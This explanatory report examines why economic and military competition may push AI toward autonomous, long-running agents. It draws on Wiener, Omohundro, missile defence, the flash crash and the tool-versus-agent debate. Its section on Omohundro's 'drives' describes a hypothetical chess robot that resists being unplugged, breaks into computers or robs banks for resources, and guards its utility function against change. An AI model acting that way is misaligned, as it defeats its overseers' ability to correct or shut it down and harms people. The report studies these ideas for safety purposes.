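# Economic and military pressure toward autonomous, long-running AI agents

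## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. An everyday example is a coding agent that receives a bug report, finds the fault, changes the program and runs the tests by itself. Businesses buy such agents to save time and labour. Armed forces want them for situations where a person would react too slowly or could not stay in contact with the machine. Many writers on AI safety think developers will find this demand hard to resist. They conclude that the world will need good methods for teaching AI systems what people want, and will need them sooner than if people kept approving every action.

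The reasoning has four steps.

1. Buyers gain from agents that act faster and need less supervision.
2. Rivalry makes developers supply such agents, because a developer that declines loses customers or contracts to one that does not.
3. The resulting agents take more actions between one human check and the next.
4. Mistakes about what people want therefore do harm sooner, so people need better ways of teaching AI systems what they want at an earlier date.

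Step 1 treats two largely separate gains, speed and savings in labour, as one. The computer scientist Omohundro (2013) observed in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that a system that must wait for a person before it does anything new can act only on a human time scale. In a contest over seconds or milliseconds, the slower side loses. The savings in labour do not depend on speed. Omohundro noted that an owner can copy a self-running agent cheaply, while a system that needs a lot of human attention costs much more to replicate. Armed forces have a further reason to want autonomy, also separate from speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions the hope that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or an enemy has cut them.

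Simple arithmetic connects steps 3 and 4. An agent that takes *r* actions an hour and is checked every *T* hours takes *n* = *rT* actions between checks. Suppose that each action has a small chance *p* of resting on a wrong idea of what the user wants, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake between checks is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 2 percent over 20 actions and about 63 percent over 1,000. Getting it back to 2 percent over 1,000 actions would require an error rate of roughly one in fifty thousand. These figures are illustrative, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent (an agent that misreads its job at the start will probably go on misreading it). Still, an error rate that was tolerable under frequent checks can become intolerable when checks are rarer, even if the agent gets no worse.

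### Agents, tools and supervisors

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines one in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. That definition includes systems that ask permission before every step, which this report does not count as autonomous.

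A tool AI answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves any action to people. (Anthropic's definition uses "tools" differently, to mean the programs that an agent operates.) A chatbot that drafts an email is a tool AI, while a system that drafts the email, sends it and deals with the reply is an agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers increasingly aim to build systems that can work out how to carry out an instruction as loose as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The distinction is not sharp, because a product sold as a tool becomes an agent if a manager accepts every recommendation without reading it.

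A system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve each action before it happens. If the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can intervene, the human is "on the loop."

Whether a human is in the loop depends largely on what counts as one action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) describes weapons with a human in the loop as those that engage only targets a human operator has selected. These include some guided missiles that nobody steers after launch. The operator approves the target but not the course corrections, much as someone might approve a coding agent's plan and then leave it to run. An autonomous weapon can also be supervised. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator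 can override, so long as the weapons can select and engage targets without further input.

In value learning, an AI system uses people's behaviour, statements or judgements to infer what they want. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the aim as a system that "learns what I want" and helps bring it about. "What I want" may mean anything from a person's aims in the present task (narrow value learning) to what the person wants over the very long run (ambitious value learning). The system has to infer this because instructions leave things out. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to incomplete contracts, because nobody can write down in advance the right choice for every situation an agent might meet, and the gaps have to be filled some other way.

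### Three meanings of "long horizon"

Writers on AI agents use "long horizon" to mean at least three different quantities, and they often cite evidence about one to support a claim about another.

The task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The standard measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research group METR keeps up to date. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour task horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the agent may finish in far less than two hours.

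The unattended run is how long an agent works between human checks, measured in clock time or number of actions. Anthropic approximates it for its coding agent, Claude Code, with the length of a "turn", which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This length depends on the user's habits as well as the model's ability, since one person may let a model run all night while another stops the same model every minute.

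An agent can have a long run without a long task horizon. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among many workers. An agent that works through them overnight has a long unattended run on fairly short tasks. A long task horizon also does not necessarily mean that an agent can manage a long unattended run. METR (2026) raises the case of an AI with a three-year task horizon. It is unclear whether such a system would replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with no feedback at all, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person.

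An agent's goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes it pursues lie. A coding agent may work for three days only to produce a program that passes its tests. By contrast, a system that proposes investments to a pension fund once a year pursues outcomes decades away, yet it never acts unattended because the trustees approve every trade. A long goal horizon also makes supervision hard, since a supervisor cannot easily judge a step whose payoff is years off. In Arbital's article, Christiano notes that a system pursuing someone's long-term preferences might, over months and years, choose very different subgoals from that person's own. Fears about AI systems gathering money or influence for later use mainly concern systems with long goal horizons, and neither a long task horizon nor a long unattended run is enough to show that a system has one.

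### Speed without length, and length without speed

Speed is separate from all three. A missile-defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome has seconds to act, and Omohundro uses it as his example of a case in which lives depend on those seconds. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons allowed for such systems by permitting supervised weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, in local defence against attacks that were "time-critical" or meant to overwhelm the defenders by their numbers. The system's mission is short and fixed. Commanders and engineers decide beforehand what it should protect and what it may shoot at, and its goal horizon ends with the interception. Speed does weaken the human on the loop, because the power to halt the system is of little use if the engagement ends before the operator has read the display. But the mistake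 to fear is that the system takes a friendly aircraft for a missile, which is a failure to recognise the target rather than a failure to specify what the defenders want.

A software agent might spend four days moving a company's billing program to a new programming language. A day's delay would not matter, but the agent still runs unattended because a person's attention costs money and because, as Anthropic points out, approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Over four days it will face many choices that its instructions do not cover, such as whether to delete the old records after copying them, write to a customer whose account looks wrong, or rent more server space. An employee could answer any of these questions in a minute, but if the agent does not ask, the result depends on how well it infers the answer.

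The missile-defence case is good evidence that some buyers need machine speed but poor evidence that they need value learning, and the reverse is true of the billing agent. An argument that takes its urgency from missile defence and its dangers from billing treats two different systems as one. Some systems do combine speed with long operation, such as a trading program that makes decisions in milliseconds all day. In these systems both *r* and *T* increase *n* = *rT*, but an argument based on them needs its own evidence.

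### How each step can fail

The steps can fail separately, so a reader may accept three of them and still reject the conclusion.

Buyers may not gain from an agent that needs less supervision, because it saves money only if its mistakes cost less than the supervision did. METR warns that where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify, some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more before they are worth automating. Doubling an agent's task horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

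Rivalry may not have the effect described in step 2. Developers can compete on control as well as on autonomy, and Hadfield and Koh treat the choice of when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should defer to a person as a matter of design. They also list how competition affects the kinds of agents developers build as an important question for economists. Buyers can set limits too. The US Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, although "appropriate" is a loose term. A law or an agreement among developers could also remove the penalty for holding back. But even if step 2 fails, a developer with no rivals might build the same agents because customers like them.

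Even if developers supply more capable agents, those agents may not take more actions between checks. A better model may do the same job in fewer actions, which METR says is a large part of why agents finish sooner than people. Anthropic notes that greater capability can shorten turns, as can subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a job at the same time. Subagents can cut the clock time of a run while the number of actions stays the same or rises, so a shorter run doesn't necessarily mean fewer actions. The number of actions between checks depends on whether users give more capable agents harder jobs or have them finish the same jobs sooner.

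Step 4 can fail in more ways than any other step. An agent can understand a request and still do harm through incompetence. It can also know what its user wants and act against it because its training rewarded something else; Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimizing. Better inference about what people want does little to fix either problem. When an agent does misjudge what people want, there are easier remedies, such as keeping backups or restricting what the agent can access. In Anthropic's view, effective oversight does not require approving every action, provided that someone can intervene when it matters.

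Christiano replies more directly in the Arbital article that a system can keep gathering data and querying its users as circumstances change, so it doesn't need every answer in advance. If asking is easy, fairly modest value learning could suffice for a long time. But asking is easy only when someone is free to answer and the work can wait, and every question uses some of the time or labour that the buyer was paying to save.

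## From 1960: speed as a reason to remove humans from decisions

In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an essay by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) argued that interfering with a machine takes time, so people may not always be able to change what it is doing, contrary to what many assumed. He granted that people may eventually understand every machine they make, but they may do so long after the machine has finished its task, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake.

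This argument does not depend on machines being smarter than people. Wiener's best example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, at a time when chess programs still played like fair amateurs. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. A human on the loop may similarly be able to stop a system but not know when to do so.

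Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his first example, a learning machine decides when to start a nuclear war. Its programmers have to train it on war games, since nobody could survive enough real nuclear wars to learn from them. If the game's scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that destroys the country. In his second example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

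Wiener treated the war machine and the bottle factory as cases of people and machines working on different time scales, but only the war machine example depends on machine speed. The factory makes bottles at an ordinary industrial pace. Its owner is ruined because nobody compared output with sales for half a year, and a monthly stock count would have saved him. In the terms of the previous section, the war machine has a high *r* (actions per hour) and the factory has a long *T* (hours between checks).

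### The price of an approval

Suppose a machine takes *m* minutes per step, a person takes *h* minutes to review a step, and people review a fraction *f* of the steps. If the machine waits during each review, the average time per step is *m* + *f*·*h* minutes. The table gives this average for ten-minute reviews (*h* = 10).

| Machine time per step | Every step reviewed | One step in ten reviewed | No reviews |
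|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 0.1 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes |

Reviewing one step in ten instead of all of them makes the work 11/2 = 5.5 times as fast with the slower machine and about 9.2 times as fast with the faster one, because reviews now take up nearly all of the time. For a buyer who reviews every step, the faster machine speeds up the whole process by only about 9 percent. But a buyer who already reviews only one step in ten has a strong reason to drop the remaining reviews, which are presumably the ones somebody thought most worth keeping. Dropping them makes the work twice as fast with the slower machine and 11 times as fast with the faster one.

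The formula counts only delay, but reviewers must also be paid. At a dollar a minute, a ten-minute review costs $10 however fast the machine is. If one step in a thousand contains a mistake and the reviewer always catches it, reviewing each step covers the reviewer's pay only if a mistake would cost more than $10,000.

There are also ways to cut the delay without giving up the check. The machine can do other work while it waits, or the reviewer can look only at the risky steps. If a step is easy to undo, the review can come afterwards. Delay therefore hurts most where each step depends on the last, the steps come quickly and nobody can reverse them.

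### Missile defence

Missile defence comes close to that description. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a gun with its own radar that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without an operator's command. If a review takes longer than the missile's remaining flight, people cannot approve each shot and have to make their decisions beforehand.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, considered how the designers of Israel's Iron Dome have to decide which rockets it should intercept. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The designers therefore have to weigh the expected harm from a rocket against the cost of intercepting it. If an interception works with probability *s*, and a rocket left alone would do damage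 *D* with probability *q*, firing is worthwhile when *s*·*q*·*D* is more than $100,000. Omohundro's slides, *The Impact of AI and Robotics*, give Iron Dome's success rate in 2012 as 90 percent. At that rate, and with damage of $10 million (an invented figure), the system should fire at any rocket with more than about a 1.1 percent chance of hitting. People still make the difficult judgement of what value to give *D* when lives are at stake, but they make it before the attack.

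In 2003, the American Patriot system showed how decisions made in advance can go wrong. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

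The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot deployments, which created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to kill someone. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. This carries its own risk, because a crew that waits for better information can avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft like the Tornado but may die if the object on the screen is a missile.

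### Trading and its brakes

In high-frequency trading, firms use programs that place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second. A firm that asked a person to approve each order would lose nearly every trade to one that did not. The best-known failure of fast trading is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which US securities and futures regulators described in a joint report that September. A large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target selling rate was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms began trading contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At its lowest, the Dow Jones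 index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below the previous day's close. It recovered most of the loss within minutes.

The selling program had much the same fault as Wiener's bottle factory. Its users wanted to sell no faster than the market could absorb, and they used trading volume to estimate that pace. The estimate failed when the volume came from firms trading mostly with one another.

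An automatic rule helped end the fall by pausing trading on the futures exchange for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas a Patriot crew cannot undo a launch.

Regulators then added price limits for individual stocks and tightened the circuit breakers, which halt the whole market after a large fall. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The circuit breakers halted the US market four times in March 2020. Fifteen minutes is a very long time for a trading program, and it gives people time to think. Because the halt applies to every firm at once, no firm loses business to a rival by waiting.

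So competition over speed does not always drive people out of the decision. But circuit breakers can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual stocks and funds caused more than 1,200 trading halts, which made it hard for traders to value many funds. Circuit breakers also depend on exchanges that all the traders must use and that can refuse their orders, and opposing armed forces have no similar institution.

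### The Air Force's "weakest component"

Nine days after the flash crash, the chief scientist of the US Air Force, Werner Dahm, sent his superiors a long study of the technologies it should invest in up to 2030. The study, the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), said that by then humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". Omohundro later cited this as a prediction that humans would be "the weakest link" in many systems by 2030. Dahm had said, however, that the study was neither a prediction nor a forecast, only an assessment of what was technically achievable, and that its conclusions were not necessarily the Air Force's official position. He was less careful in public. Mayer (2010), in *Chief Scientist describes future technology*, quotes him telling a symposium that August that by 2030 it would "absolutely" no longer be true that humans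 were more capable than machines.

Dahm argued from speed, expecting autonomous systems to give the Air Force an advantage over adversaries "limited to human planning and decision speeds". He gave at least as much weight to money, since he wanted research to cut operating costs and manpower was the largest cost he listed. Although he saw people as the weak component, he wanted to couple them more closely to machines through better interfaces rather than simply remove them. He also considered drugs, implants and even genetic modification to improve human performance.

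Dahm also said that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of the inputs a highly adaptive system might meet. The Air Force therefore could not certify anything beyond fairly low levels of autonomy in 2010, and he thought suitable verification methods might take a decade or more to develop. An adversary that did not care about certification could field highly adaptive systems sooner. He proposed developing better verification methods so that the Air Force could catch up without giving up its standards.

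Other defence officials and writers were also cautious about removing people from decisions. Mica Endsley, a later Air Force chief scientist, said there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous Horizons*. She wanted automation to help people absorb the flood of sensor data. Theunissen and Suarez argue that high autonomy is undesirable for many tasks and that the best designs combine human and autonomous control, according to the preface to *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre that includes their chapter.

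### Omohundro's paper

Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) combined the argument from speed with a theory about the kind of machines that the demand for speed would produce. Omohundro reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that the paper had become the most downloaded article in its journal's history, after the publisher issued a press release about chess robots and Judgment Day. Eshelman and Derrick's *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (2015), published in a US military journal, drew on the paper and called for a Defense Department working group on goal-driven agents.

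The paper defines autonomous systems as ones whose designers have not fixed the response to every condition in advance. Unlike the definition used here, this one does not mention approval, so a checkers program that learns would qualify even if a person approved every move.

Omohundro's economic examples were high-frequency trading and programs that bid in the last moments of an online auction. His military examples were missile defence, cyber warfare and drones. He also cited a 2011 Defense Department plan as evidence that the Pentagon wanted full autonomy for ground-based weapons. But the sentence he quotes from the plan in his slides is about unmanned ground vehicles, many of which carry no weapons.

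Omohundro illustrated the pressure from cheap copying with a proposed software agent that would rent out storage space or computing time, take payment in bitcoin and hire people online for anything it could not do. If every copy of such an agent needs a supervisor, the labour cost of review (*f*·*h* for every step) soon exceeds the cost of the software. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Omohundro wrote that arms races also press developers to release systems sooner than is desirable. This claim concerns how fast people build and release machines, so it could be true even of machines that act slowly.

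Omohundro then argued that these pressures favour approximately "rational" systems, in the economist's sense. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Economists have shown that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently. Where mistakes are deadly or very expensive, he expected designers to avoid inconsistency by building systems that maximize expected utility.

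In Omohundro's formal version, a system receives an input and then acts at each of *N* steps. A utility function *U* scores the whole sequence of inputs, and the system has probabilities for the inputs that would follow its actions. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected utility across all possible futures, assuming that it will also choose well later. With *S* possible inputs and *A* possible actions, a direct calculation takes on the order of *N*·*S*ᴺ·*A*ᴺ operations. Ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps already require about 10²¹, so real systems have to approximate. Omohundro expected them to progress from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation, and then to redesigning themselves as computing power grew.

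The danger comes from what Omohundro (2008) called "drives", tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". In the series of posts that ends with *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he illustrated them with a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many chess games as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to stop people from unplugging it. It could win more games with more computing power and money, which gives it a reason to break into computers or rob banks. It would also protect its utility function from change, because a robot that also played checkers would play less chess. The function neither rewards nor penalizes harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found these arguments intuitively compelling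 but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them in mathematical form.

### The scaffolding remedy

Omohundro did not think a ban or an off switch would be enough. He proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", named after the wooden forms that ancient builders used to hold up a stone arch until it could support itself. Developers would start with limited systems and prove mathematically that each would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under stated conditions, and not improve itself in ways that removed these limits. Before anyone built more powerful and less limited successors, people would use these first systems to model human values and forms of government, and to prove that the successors would be safe.

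Omohundro acknowledged that a proof is only as good as its model of the machine and its surroundings, and that a system with a reason to break its constraints would exploit any gap between the model and reality. He therefore wanted the utility function to favour obeying the constraints as well. For systems that act in the physical world, he thought designers could at best put tight limits on the probability of a bad outcome. He also warned that anyone with the design of a powerful system could make it harmful with a simple change to its utility function. He thought pervasive surveillance might be necessary to catch such systems early, though he hoped AI could limit the surveillance to narrowly defined dangers.

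The strategy is hard to reconcile with the first half of his paper, because rivals that push one another to deploy quickly will not want to wait for proofs. Dahm had raised much the same problem about certification four years earlier. Omohundro also noted that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones to keep up with them. The scaffolding could work if the proofs turned out to be quick, or if a common rule made everyone wait, as a trading halt does. Omohundro did want laws and enforcement for autonomous systems, but the strategy includes no way to get competing states to agree on them.

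### How far the argument from speed reaches

Speed is a good reason not to require human approval for every action during an engagement or a burst of trading. But before the next attack, people can inspect everything a missile-defence system did. Long unattended runs, like that of the billing agent described earlier, need a further reason.

The drives also need a long goal horizon, which in Omohundro's formula means a large *N* and a utility function that rewards distant outcomes. The chess robot can use money it gets this year to win games next year. Iron Dome's controller, which Omohundro says also weighs expected costs and benefits, does so only for the rockets now in the air, and it can only fire or hold. Acquiring more interceptors for next year would not improve its score. Designers could therefore follow Omohundro's reasoning about rationality and still build a system without these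 drives. Pressure for speed may even favour systems without them, because the computation required grows exponentially with *N*, and a system that must respond in milliseconds has little time to calculate far ahead. A system could pick up long-range aims in training and then act on them quickly, but the need for speed would not explain why it had them.

In February 2013 Omohundro forecast that people would design and deploy very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so". Ten years later the most famous AI system was ChatGPT, which was still mainly a tool AI. General-purpose coding agents became serious commercial products in 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic could study how long its customers left them running. Omohundro's timing was about right if "or so" covers two or three years.

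His reasons for it were less accurate. He relied on the growth of computing power and on the military and economic pressures described above, and he expected designers to aim for systems that maximize a utility function. The agents that people built were language models trained on huge amounts of human text, and nobody had written a utility function for them to maximize. They were first widely used in software development, where an hour's delay seldom matters. The fast systems on his list, such as trading programs and missile defences, were already in use in 2013. These developments fit his point about cheap copying and saved labour better than his point about speed.

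## From 2012: the dispute over whether competition favours agents over tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making advanced AI "friendly" to people. One of his objections, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the Institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed to Omohundro's 2008 paper on drives, which begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. Karnofsky thought people could build tools instead.

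Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as he thought they could in nearly all existing software, they can leave the execution out. He expected a very capable tool to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and even to help people work out how to make agents safe.

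Karnofsky also answered two objections that bear on competition. The first was that a system may need new data to score its options well, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people, who could drop particular review steps once experience showed the process worked. This is sensible engineering, but dropping review steps can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

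The other objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore theories of how to make AI friendly, because applying them would slow the project down. The remedy would instead be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. If he was right, better value learning would do little good even in a world full of agents, because the people who most needed it wouldn't use it. His answer fits a secret project to seize power better than ordinary commerce. A company that sells a coding agent loses customers when the agent misunderstands them, so it has a reason to adopt value learning that improves the product. It has less reason to pay for methods that mainly protect other people.

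Early critics doubted that leaving out the execution step would add much safety. One reader of the forum post sketched a program that works out a plan for "peace on earth" and waits for the user to press Enter. In the sketch, the user does so, and two years later only the crickets are left. Approving a plan doesn't protect users who can't tell what it will do. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, renamed Karnofsky's tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which emphasises the planning that tools and agents have in common. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the most effective plan might recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it may be the most capable resource the owner has. The tool could give this advice without any wish for freedom, because the advice may be correct.

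### People as a source of delay and error

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that agents beat tools because they act without waiting for people and because the freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

Gwern's economic argument starts from the losses caused by waiting for approval, covered in the previous section. He adds that as the machine improves, the person may start to make the results worse. His example is "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during the game. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and even people who were not grandmasters contributed a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, by his account, players increasingly won because their human opponent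 made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly help by preparing openings.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, though. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the result is known within hours, so a team can find out whether its human member helps. A firm that lets an agent handle customer complaints has no such clear measure of success. The person who reviews the agent's replies may be the only one who knows that the firm would rather lose money on a refund than lose a particular customer, even if that person catches few errors.

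Gwern also thinks that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. He accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### How acting could make a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is that an agent can choose what data it learns from, decide how long to think and run experiments, while a conventional predictor learns from whatever data its developers supply.

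A toy problem shows how much the choice of data can matter. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is labelled "low" or "high", and a program has to find the single cutoff between them to within one part in a thousand. If it learns from numbers picked at random, it will need on the order of a thousand labelled examples. If it can choose which numbers to have labelled, it can start at 0.5 and keep picking the midpoint of the remaining range, which takes only ten labels because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of *ε* falls from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*). The savings on real problems are usually much smaller.

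Choosing how much computation to spend on each input can help in a similar way. Suppose nine in ten images take one unit of computation to classify and the rest take ten. A program that spends the same amount on every image needs ten units per image to get them all right, while one that stops once its confidence is high enough needs an average of 1.9.

Gwern's example of learning by experiment is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. They then had it play against itself, and it became better than any human. Self-play produced positions that appeared in none of those human games. Experiments matter even more where success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so there is almost nothing to learn from a recording of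 its movements. A robot that tries its best guess and then improves on it will make progress.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can use any strategy open to a tool, and its best strategy must be at least as good as the tool's best. This is true, but developers have to find a strategy by training, and the agent's larger set of strategies takes more searching. Gwern acknowledges that the extra freedom uses up data and computing power, and that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

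A larger gap separates this argument from the conclusion that competition favours autonomous agents. Most of the "actions" in Gwern's examples are choices about which image to study next or how long to keep calculating, and AlphaGo's experiments took place on a simulated board. A developer could train a system in these ways and then sell it as a tool that only gives advice. The argument is therefore better evidence that developers will let systems act during training than that customers will let them act unsupervised afterwards. The two are connected, however, because a model trained to run commands and fix its own errors in a simulated computer already has most of the abilities a coding agent needs.

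### Services, predictors and spreadsheets

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler criticized the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single mind that rationally pursues its goals. He instead pictured a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any one system having the goal of improving itself. Gwern summarizes the report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. But Drexler does not dismiss worries about agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he describes the importance of these worries as "assumed, not debated".

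The main difficulty with this picture is deciding who coordinates the services. The billing program from the first section, for example, has to move to a new programming language. One service could translate the code, another could test it and a third could compare the old records with the new. If an employee passes the work from one service to the next, the employee's time becomes the bottleneck again. If software does it, the whole arrangement may be an autonomous agent even though none of its parts is. The divisions are still useful because each service has a limited job and budget, and the handovers between services are natural places for a check. A company could have a person check the one handover where old records are about to be deleted and automate the rest.

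Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks the dispute is more about specialization than competition. He agrees that people will build useful agents and does not insist on a human in the loop. But he thinks most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. He estimated that in a chatbot such as the one built on GPT-3.5, 99.9 percent of the computation went into this predictor, with a light "adapter" added afterwards to make it useful.

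This is a good reply to Gwern's argument about learning, because these models became very capable without choosing their own data. It matters less to the economic argument, because a company can use 99.9 percent of its computation to train the predictor and the rest to turn it into an agent. The percentage is also a poor guide to current models, as developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Even a pure predictor may not be purely a tool. Gwern had thought the idea of agents hidden inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents.

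Spreadsheets are a simpler counterexample. They sit idle until someone opens them, and after more than forty years no self-directed spreadsheet has driven them from the market. People often work out what they think by changing a number in a spreadsheet and seeing what happens, and an agent that finished the job for them would defeat the purpose. Trading firms do use autonomous programs, but restrict what they may do because the firms want profits rather than autonomy for its own sake. Customers evidently do not want as much autonomy as possible in every product. But a tool's survival is little evidence of who uses it, since a spreadsheet would remain in use even if an agent replaced the person who fills it in and emails the result.

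### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accepted that AI systems would act autonomously, and their category of "short-term AI" includes systems that drive cars and trade shares. But they doubted that systems with long-range goals would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman asked readers to imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. For the AI-run firm to win decisively, its long-range strategy would have to be much better than what a person could manage with good short-term AI. They thought this unlikely because the world is too unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but for a date several months away it does little better than the seasonal average. They expected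 the same pattern in planning for companies and countries, where extra intelligence would help a great deal over days or months but much less over decades.

Barak and Edelman also argued that if raw intelligence were the key to long-range planning, firms would hire much cleverer chief executives. On tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits, men who later became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 above, although they earned roughly a third as much as the chief executives.

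This evidence is weak because boards also look for experience, contacts and an ability to handle people, so the scores of those they hire cannot isolate the value of planning ability. And 0.85 standard deviations is well above average. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay and said good evidence was very hard to find. The weather comparison is also flawed, because a small edge can decide a contest even when it barely improves average accuracy. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win a battle because of it. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest where nobody can place a large bet on a slightly better forecast.

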